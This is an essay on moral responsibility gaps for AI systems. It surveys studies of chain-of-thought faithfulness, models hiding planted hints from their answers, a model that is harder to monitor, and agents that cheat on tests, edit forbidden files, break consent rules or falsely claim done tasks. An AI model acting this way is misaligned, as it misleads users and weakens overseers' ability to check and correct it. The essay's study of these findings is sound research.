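Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on home loans. The system reads each application, writes to the applicant, and adjusts its own scoring every month as earlier borrowers repay or default. The bank has removed ethnicity from the data, but the system has learned to mark down applicants from certain streets. Among applicants with equal incomes, debts and repayment records, it approves 70% of those from the ethnic majority and 40% of those from a minority. Leila, who belongs to the minority, is refused a loan, loses the house she wanted and complains.

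The bank is responsible under List and Pettit's conditions because it faced a morally significant choice, could have compared the approval rates, and could have suspended the system. The system has a better excuse. Even if it could judge that discrimination is wrong, it lacked the information to notice that it was discriminating, because the bank had hidden the applicants' ethnicity from it to keep it fair.

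Floridi and Sanders do not require the system to know what it is doing. If the threshold allows a difference of at most five percentage points between equally qualified groups, a system that produces a thirty-point difference is accountable for it. But an observer who looks at one application at a time sees only a rejection that any bank might issue, and cannot detect the discrimination at that level of abstraction. Johnson would hold the people whose aims the system serves responsible for Leila's rejection. Véliz would also hold people responsible, namely those who designed the system, deployed it and should have supervised it.

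Under Masley's approach, engineers would retrain the system until it stopped discriminating. This might take weeks, which is probably faster than anyone could rid a hundred human loan officers of the same prejudice. Later applicants would benefit, but retraining would not give Leila a house, an explanation or compensation. On the more careful corrective account, retraining would not count as holding the system responsible, because the system would not have changed in response to her complaint.

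Noh would divide the work of putting things right among the bank, the developers, the staff who operated the system and perhaps the system itself. That might get the fault fixed sooner, but each of them could also send Leila to one of the others.

The verdicts differ more sharply if nobody was careless. Suppose the bank had run the best tests available and found no discrimination, and the bias appeared with a monthly adjustment a few days before Leila applied. On List's conditions the bank may be excused, because it had no reasonable access to the information it needed, and there may be nobody left to blame. To prepare for such cases, List would have regulators allow the system only if it could itself be responsible or a legal representative had accepted responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that such agreements plausibly fill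 the gap only where independent grounds exist for holding a group responsible. For instance, the bank could promise in advance to pay Leila without being to blame for what happened to her.

The other verdicts hardly change. The system is still the source of the harm, engineers still need to retrain it, and everyone on Noh's list still has a duty to help. None of these verdicts depends on fault, so Leila could accept them all without knowing whether anyone had wronged her.

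## Whether present AI systems meet the conditions

If Leila asked why the bank had refused her a loan, a current language model could write her a clear and courteous explanation. The explanation would meet the requirement of answerability only if it gave the reasons that produced the refusal. If the system had lowered her score because of the street she lived on, a letter about her savings would not meet it. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" when it matches what led to the output, and they can test this without examining the model's internal workings.

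### Stated reasons and planted hints

The usual test plants a reason and checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the question again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
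3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint presumably made the difference there.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched answers 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

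These percentages are rough. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, whereas an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39% for that model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young thinks his more explicit hints may explain part of the difference. Still, both studies found that models often don't mention something that changed their answer.

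The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. A keyword search found references to it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, which seems too strong. His prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a student who circles C in an exam doesn't note where the idea came from. But Leila would receive only the final letter, so an omission matters to her whatever its cause.

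Some researchers doubt that the test measures the right thing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Perhaps the professor's opinion leads the model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments then help determine its answer. Two other results suggest that this is partly right. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning to predict whether it would use a hint. They predicted this as well as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought, so the outcome was at least partly settled early. But in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues took the opening of a model's reasoning about one move in a simple grid world, pasted it into another decision and forced the model to act.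 The action followed the pasted text. Written reasoning can therefore influence what a model does without fully explaining why the model does it.

People do badly on similar tests. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the right-hand pair almost four times as often as the left-hand one, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. If people had to fully explain what caused a choice in order to be answerable for it, hardly anyone would be answerable for their choices.

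### Explaining oneself afterwards

Holding someone answerable usually means asking them afterwards why they did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with mistakes that models made without any planted hint. For instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code that produced numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 attempts it gave the range as 2 to 9. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts. A good answer to "Why did you say 9?" would therefore mention the misleading names.

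*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses an even smaller change, adding the word "secretly" to a story in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. If the model's decision changes, a faithful explanation of the new decision should mention the secrecy.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of experiments like the one with Gemma. The models became much better at predicting which edits would change their own behaviour, including in settings absent from the training. But when one model was trained on the records of another, it predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other did. The training had apparently taught each model about a pattern of behaviour, and there was no sign that a model had better access to its own reasons than an outsider.

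Explanations can be useful without such access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do, and for the best models this corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an accident investigator can also explain why an engineer got a beam wrong without being answerable for the beam. Asking a model to explain a prediction may also change the prediction, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), so the explanation may apply to a slightly different decision from the one in dispute.

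This checking is easier when people can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might then build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

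### Reports on internal states

A model can describe its own thoughts convincingly without having examined them, just as it can apologise without remorse. To get round this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that text in capital letters caused in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, subtracted the activity caused by a comparison prompt, and added the difference to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation. When asked whether it noticed an injected thought, the model said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before the added activity had affected its output, so it could not have detected it by rereading its own words.

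Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that their false alarm rate was roughly zero. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". He counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, gets its information internally, and comes from a representation of the state rather than just a tendency to say the word. His experiments did not directly demonstrate the last criterion. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applied the same four criteria and found some support for that one.

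Later work suggests the ability is real but narrow. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the transcript contained no clue. The models' responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which light extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. It also cites a rival explanation from Lederman and Mahowald, that the injection may only make the preceding text look unusual to the model. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes other research that found no privileged self-access when models answered questions about their own grasp of language.

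Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to ownership of an act. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intended. People make a comparable mistake. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. The volunteers noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they often explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

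So models can sometimes report on what is happening inside them. But the experiments concern single concepts that a researcher inserted, and they do not show that instance B in the roof example could explain why it lowered the load figure.

### Keeping to rules and commitments

List defines control as an agent's own beliefs and desires making the difference to what it does. He does not claim that present systems have it, although he mentions that the philosopher Martela thinks agents built on language models already have a functional kind of free will. Some experiments at least show that what a model has read about its task greatly affects its conduct. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents had to write code when the tests contradicted the specification. Five models cheated 88% of the time but stopped altogether once the instruction made clear whether the tests or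 the specification had priority. Two Claude models followed the specification without the clarification.

Agents have more trouble following rules on long tasks, even when they have seen the rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined 1,016 violations by persistent agents in realistic work environments. In 99.1% of them, the rule had been visible to the agent. A closer look at 98 violations found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents usually justified overriding the rule by citing the user's goal. They often turned to an exception after the normal route was blocked. One agent noted that a procedure was for re-sending payments that the bank had returned, then used it in a case that didn't qualify.

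*BABA-Bench* (2026) had agents arrange care on behalf of patients. The agents read the instructions on consent in 76% of runs but still often broke them, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. Among runs that achieved everything the patient needed, the median first breach came 42% of the way through, which is too early to be explained by running out of time.

A person who breaks a rule they have just written down usually has less of an excuse than one who never saw it. These results therefore do not show that agents lack control, because people knowingly break rules as well and others blame them for it. The excuses are even alike. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* compares the agents' reasoning with accounts that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza collected from offenders in the 1950s, in which people accepted a norm in general and suspended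 it for the case at hand. DeepSeek V4 Pro edited a file it had orders to leave alone, on the grounds that this was "a special case where the test has a bug". (The researchers searched the transcripts for such examples, so these do not show how common the excuses are.)

An agent's stated commitments are a poor guide to whether it will keep them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent professed a strong commitment to compliance in every run, scoring at least 4 out of 5. Under pressure, the agents then broke the rules in 2.9% of runs with Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM. These rates are fairly low, but because the agents professed strong commitment in every run, an operator could not use their statements to tell the reliable runs from the others.

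AI systems sometimes make promises they have no way of keeping. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A chatbot without a scheduling tool does not run again until the user writes, so it cannot send the reminder. Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, either promised the impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of replies. Human checks suggest that the automatic grader was too strict, but the rate is still at least 31.5% after a cautious correction. Telling the models what they could not do lowered the uncorrected rate to 25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, but it was also the grader. This matters for signing because a signer often commits to doing something later, and needs to know whether they will be around to do it.

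Compliance also depends on the kind of rule and how people phrase it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that helped people reflect on their experiences. The agent kept rules that a grader could check by counting, such as limits on length, but it still praised participants in about a third of its turns after its instructions told it not to. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Grok and DeepSeek models mostly stopped complying when a rule's wording was weaker than an outright command, whereas GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied almost regardless of the verb. Compliance collapsed in every model when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption. An employee might well give way to a manager too, but an agent that signed off safety checks would need to identify when a manager has no authority to waive them.

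Model behaviour may be improving. OpenAI says, based on its own tests, that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Together with the fall in monitorability, these results suggest that Astra misbehaves less often but that its misbehaviour may be harder to detect.

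### Moral judgement under rewording

Wolf's JoJo could not see that torture was wrong. A system that does better must respond to what is morally relevant, and one sign that it does is that its verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant details change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A separate AI model rewrote the stories, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B gave 129,156 verdicts.

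Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when they judged the same text again. Changing the point of view, for example by replacing the storyteller's "I" with "the main person", changed 24.3% of verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that every one kept the original moral conflict.

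A reader might reasonably treat a first-person story with more suspicion, since the narrator is pleading their own case, but a change in the form of the request doesn't justify a different verdict. When the researchers kept the story the same and changed only that form, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict, verdicts from the structured formats agreed just 67.6% of the time. If Leila's refusal depended on whether a form put the "reasons" box above or below the "decision" box, she would be right to doubt that the reasons had led to the decision.

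Human moral judgement is also unsteady. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people read similar dilemmas affected their verdicts, and that professional philosophers were no more resistant than anyone else. Their tests differ too much from the models' tests to compare rates. The models' verdicts changed most in ambiguous cases, especially those where nobody was to blame, and people would probably waver there too. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be steadier.

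Even steady verdicts would not show that a system understands morality, because a program with no such understanding could produce them by always blaming the narrator. The test can expose verdicts that depend on the wrong things, but passing it would not answer Véliz's question of whether the system cares about the right ones.

### Whether anything can be bad for a model

Penalties affect what models do. Training can make an unwanted output rarer, and even describing a penalty can have an effect. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* reports that compliance by Google's Gemini depended on the size of the fine in the scenario, but the fine took nothing from Gemini itself.

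It is unknown whether anything can be bad for a model itself. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) observe that people infer suffering in other animals from shared evolution and similar nervous systems, and that software has neither. They cite a 2023 review by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who derived signs of consciousness from several scientific theories and found that no AI system of the time satisfied them. The review did not rule out consciousness in future systems, and its method can give a firm answer only if we know which theory is right. Pasandi and Pasandi also cite Chalmers, who concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter.

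Self-reports are behaviour too, so a model could write "that was painful", or deny being in pain, whether or not it had felt anything. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse performed better. What a model says about its inner life therefore depends partly on how a company has trained it to talk. People's reports of pain can also be false, but a doctor can at least look for an injury.

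Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's published safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using tools that read a model's internal activity to look for, among other things, negative emotions the model had not expressed. Nobody can say how often the tools are right in such cases, because the true answer is unknown. On questions where the researchers could check, such as which edit would change a model's answer, three tools of this kind gave no help beyond what the transcript provided. This doesn't show that the tools are wrong about emotions, but it is a reason not to rely on them to claim that a model is or isn't suffering. For now, the grieving relative in Sparrow's example could not learn whether retraining or deleting a model had harmed it.

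### The conditions side by side

Better training could make a system's explanations more faithful, its rules harder to override and its moral verdicts more consistent, and an operator could give it a protected record of its past. These changes would not satisfy someone who thinks accountability requires an expressive body or organic life, because those arguments exclude machines for what they are. Fenoglio sets a third kind of condition, that the speaker be in a position where others can challenge and sanction it. He argues that even accurate self-reports would not put a system in that position, though new institutions might.

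| Condition | Who requires it | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the reasons on which one acted | Shoemaker, Smith, Brandom, Bovens | Models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that changed their answers (Young); no sign of privileged self-access (Karvonen and colleagues) | Partly met, unreliably |
| Knowing the relevant facts and rules | The traditional account, List and Pettit | The rule had appeared in 99.1% of violations (*Unfinished-Bench*) | Often met, if having the information counts as knowing |
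| Control over one's conduct | The traditional account, List and Pettit | A clearer instruction stopped the cheating (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*), but agents break rules in long tasks (*BABA-Bench*) | Partly met; weaker in long tasks |
| Moral understanding | Wolf, List and Pettit, Vallor and Vierkant | A change of viewpoint altered 24.3% of verdicts (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | Not shown; 2025 models were unsteady |
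| A lasting identity | Locke, Roy | Operators can copy, edit or erase an agent's memory | Unmet in ordinary use; engineers might supply it |
| Feeling, or something to lose | Véliz, Sparrow, Vallor and Vierkant, Roy | No agreed test; self-reports settle little (Lindsey) | Unknown |
| A position in which others can challenge and sanction it | Brandom, Fenoglio | No test of ability bears on it | Unmet today; depends on institutions |
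| An expressive body like a living creature's | Sparrow | A conceptual argument, which rests on no experiment | Unmet; if nothing with a designer can qualify, no machine could meet it |
| Organic life | Those who add this condition to Jonas's account | Present models do not maintain themselves | Unmet; if the argument is right, no non-living machine could meet it |

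## Whether anyone answers when the machine cannot

If present AI systems cannot answer for what they do, the obvious candidates to answer for them are the people who built them or set them running. Some philosophers think it would occasionally be unfair to blame these people too, which would leave nobody to answer for the harm. The argument for such a responsibility gap was first made about machines that learn.

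### Machines that nobody can predict

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, usually in a manual, and the operator takes responsibility by switching it on. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks both rules depend on control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

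A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines office tower lifts that continually adjust to traffic. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lifts have changed their own settings since installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Programmers cannot eliminate such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that blaming anyone would be unjust. He also thinks that society cannot do without such machines, so it will have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

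The argument assumes that someone who cannot predict a particular failure has no control over it. Matthias weakens this assumption in a note, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In another of his examples, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Sony could not have known when or where this would happen, but a company that sells families a robot that experiments with its gait ought to expect collisions.

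His lung cancer example is weaker still. The program is for rural areas without an experienced pathologist, and its makers accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. A patient who gets a false alarm can ask the makers to justify that choice, and they have a good answer.

Most current language models do not learn this way, because companies freeze the trained network before they release it. Matthias's description fits an agent like MJ Rathbun better, because the agent could edit its own personality file between sessions.

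### A weapon that kills prisoners

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system understood the situation and acted for reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden, or because it wanted revenge for other robots the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

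He considers three candidates and rejects them all. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) quotes his reasoning about the programmers, and *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes his conclusion about the other two.

| Candidate | Why Sparrow rejects them | What this step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | The weapon learns from experience, so its programmers can neither control nor predict its decisions | Responsibility requires control over the particular decision |
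| The commander | The weapon chooses its own targets, so blaming the commander would sometimes mean blaming them for something they did not control | Sending an autonomous agent into action does not make someone responsible for what it then decides |
| The machine | Nobody can punish it | Only a being that people can punish can be responsible |

Sparrow's case for banning the weapon rests both on there being nobody to try and on a premise about just war, that someone must be able to take responsibility for the deaths of enemies. He argues that an army that kills without meeting this condition treats its enemies like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents in war may leave nobody to blame, but he thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that typically has this result. He objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody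 decides whom they will kill.

The assumption about the commander is the most doubtful. Sparrow writes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. People do not reason this way about each other. An officer who puts a soldier with a history of murdering prisoners in charge of a prison camp shares the blame for the next murder, even though the soldier acts on his own. (The law on command responsibility takes a similar view.)

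Sparrow's description of the weapon is also in tension with his claim that autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand. The weapon has to be autonomous enough to clear its makers of responsibility, but not so autonomous that it becomes responsible itself. If it falls short of full autonomy, his reason for clearing the people around it gets weaker. He could fall back on the claim that nobody can predict what the weapon will do, but that is Matthias's argument and has the same weakness.

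### What can go missing

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher argues that people who have suffered harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many legal and moral philosophers think they are right to do so. Robots will cause more and more harm but are unlikely to meet the conditions for this sort of blame, so people will want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it. Danaher thinks this gap is much harder to fill than a gap in legal liability, where a compensation scheme could at least pay the victim.

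In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Afterwards, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. The vans could not deserve retaliation or learn from it.

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Steven Kraaijeveld replies to Danaher with a debunking argument, which undermines the reasons for holding a belief by explaining where the belief comes from. He thinks our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. If he is right, victims lose nothing they were owed when nobody is punished. People would still be angry, though, and might pick a scapegoat. His reply therefore answers the moral part of Danaher's worry better than the social part.

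Victims may also want an explanation, and everyone has an interest in preventing the next accident. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) therefore divides the problem into four parts.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | An avoidable crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
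| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis with an AI system's help |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A government that bases decisions on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits |

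Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's "moral accountability" is close to what Shoemaker and Smith call answerability. Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with the first gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that this gap can arise without a learning machine, because large bureaucracies and companies produced it long before AI.

The gaps can occur separately, as Leila's loan shows. A law could make the bank pay her without proof of fault, but its staff might still be unable to explain why it refused her. Clearer explanations from the system would help the staff, but they would not make the managers compare approval rates. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "solutionism", the hope that one technical or legal tool will fix everything. They propose "meaningful human control" instead, meaning that the whole arrangement of people and machines should respond to the relevant human reasons and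 suit human capacities. This is a sensible aim, but they only sketch how an organization would achieve it.

### Blame for taking a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's claim about the commander. According to Oimann and Tollon, he argues that a commander who cannot control whether a weapon causes a particular harm may still control the risk of that harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) make a similar point about a drunk driver in *Artificial agents*. The driver may be unable to react in time when a pedestrian steps into the road, but he is indirectly to blame because he could have left the car at home.

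Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend this to the people they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are to blame even though they were not at the scene. The same applies to someone who deliberately sets up a machine to do something wrong in order to escape blame, because setting it up is itself blameworthy.

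This is a strong reply to Matthias, because the manufacturers he describes can foresee kinds of failure even if they cannot foresee each one. It also applies to the operator of MJ Rathbun, who knew that the agent published posts nobody had read. But it applies only if somebody took an unreasonable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident through no negligence, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes, and conclude that the sober driver is not to blame. Similarly, a bank that had run the best available tests and still missed a bias would not be to blame.

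They do not count this as a responsibility gap. In their definition, a gap exists when blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did but no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it to someone.

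Anyone who accepts both premises should stop using that definition. But Sparrow can give it up and keep his argument about war. He needs only the claim that an army owes it to the people it kills to have someone who can answer for their deaths, an obligation the army can fail to meet.

Their objection to his comparison with a human pilot is more damaging. They argue that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a small child, and that nobody sees a gap in responsibility when a small child isn't blamed. The comparison with a child also supports their point about indirect blame. If a toddler fires a gun, people ask who left it loaded and within reach rather than charging the toddler.

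### Many hands and hidden hands

If the gap reduces to many hands or to collective agency, as Llorca Albareda claims, it is an older and more familiar problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that AI necessarily creates a gap, but argues that a gap would differ from many hands. A true gap would have no culprit, however long anyone investigated. By contrast, if you step in chewing gum on the pavement, somebody is to blame for dropping it, though you will never find out who. Several people were to blame for the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, and the difficulty was working out how much each had contributed.

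By this test, the Matplotlib affair was mostly a case of a hidden culprit, the anonymous operator. The distinction matters in practice because better records can identify a culprit only if someone behaved unreasonably.

### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control. They say an agent has a "control gap" if it has less control than the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. A self-driving car, for example, does not have to understand why children matter, but it has to brake for them about as reliably as an agent that does. How much control is enough depends on how much risk people can acceptably impose on others, and less risk may be acceptable from a machine than from a human. Enablers have a duty to close the gap. They might make the machine a moral agent, keep a human in control, use safety engineering, or rely on social controls such as regulation.

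This gives people something to do before anyone gets hurt, whereas Matthias's argument begins with the accident. In the loan example, the bank would have had to compare approval rates for different groups before Leila applied. But this approach offers less to a victim whom the precautions failed to protect. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, partly addresses this problem by splitting the old concept into two, one covering misaligned control and the other covering the difficulty of identifying who is to blame.

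Oimann and Tollon trace part of the disagreement to a dispute older than AI, about whether people are responsible because of their capacities or because others appropriately hold them responsible. Sparrow takes the first view, looks for a person with enough control, and finds none. Followers of Strawson such as Daniel Tigard take the second and expect our practices to adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon found no author who took the second view and also believed in a responsibility gap. This does not settle much, because Himmelreich shares Sparrow's view of responsibility and still denies the gap.

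### Taking responsibility voluntarily

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they think he overlooked the possibility that a person could volunteer. Someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. The person need not have caused the harm in any other way. In exchange for a prestigious office, they would answer for decisions they would not make and could not foresee.

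In a 2022 paper on whether people can bridge the responsibility gap at will, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejects the idea that a commander can become liable to blame and punishment for a machine's actions by declaring that she is. But he thinks people can make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened.

A signature seems able to create duties to explain and repair without making the signer a wrongdoer. If a mother offers to serve her son's prison sentence for burglary, her offer does not make her guilty, and a court that accepted it would be punishing an innocent woman. But she can promise to explain to the neighbours what happened and to pay for the broken window. This may partly meet Sparrow's concern, since victims' relatives would have someone to question. They would still have nobody to punish, so Danaher's retribution gap would remain.

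Schulzke, another critic of Sparrow, does not rely on a single volunteer. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military hierarchy already spreads responsibility among many people and can do the same for autonomous weapons.

Someone who volunteers to take responsibility for a machine also needs some power over it. Otherwise, an organization could hire someone to take the blame and carry on as before. Champagne and Tonkens ask that the volunteer have high standing. That may make the arrangement more dignified, but a general who cannot withdraw a faulty weapon is no more able than a private to prevent the next atrocity.

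### The moral crumple zone

The person who takes the blame often has not volunteered. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, even though the operator had limited control over it.

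One of the cases in Elish's 2019 paper is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious mistakes and lost control. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and then it returned control to them in the middle of an emergency. Elish thinks that explaining the crash only as pilot error leaves out how the system had shaped what the pilots could do.

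The death of Elaine Herzberg fits the same pattern. Uber had put a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

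Vasquez deserved some blame, since watching the road was her job, but the complaint is that she got too much of it. People are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and Uber chose to rely on someone doing exactly that. Sparrow fears that nobody will answer for a machine, while Elish fears that the wrong person will answer for too much. Both can happen at once. If a system makes it hard to find the people who made the important decisions, those who want a culprit may blame whoever was closest to the machine.

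### How people share out blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's worry. In a 2020 paper, Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them had erred, participants put more of the blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had erred, participants blamed the machine less. A jury that thought this way might let the maker of a faulty system off too lightly.

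The pattern may occur only under shared control. In two experiments with 200 participants each, Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) described bail decisions that an AI system or a human had made or advised on. Participants blamed the two similarly for the same task, but assigned the human more responsibility for what should happen next. They also expected both to justify their decisions, which suggests that the public wants machines to answer for their decisions whether or not machines can do so.

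Another survey project by Lima and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, is relevant to Danaher's gap. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states or that punishing them would achieve deterrence or retribution. So people may still want to punish something they know is a machine. However, all these studies used invented cases, and a juror or a bereaved relative may judge a crash differently from someone who reads about it for a few minutes.

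The Matplotlib affair provides rougher, real-world evidence. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with MJ Rathbun. These came mainly from discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog, where readers saw its version of events first.

### Conditions under which nobody answers

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues use the same affair as their test case in *No One to Blame* (August 2026). They argue that accountability is sometimes impossible however hard people try, because no available actor can explain, submit to judgement and face consequences. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

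They developed the idea in three stages. A database search returned 472 results, and after screening and further searches they chose 15 papers for close analysis. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, 13 of them technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's place in society. This gave them 20 themes in nine categories. Finally, they turned each theme into a question and used the questions to examine public documents about OpenClaw and the attack on Shambaugh.

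| Source of the failure | Categories |
|---|---|
| Structural | Responsibility spread across people and firms; actors that nobody can sanction; unclear or unknown rules |
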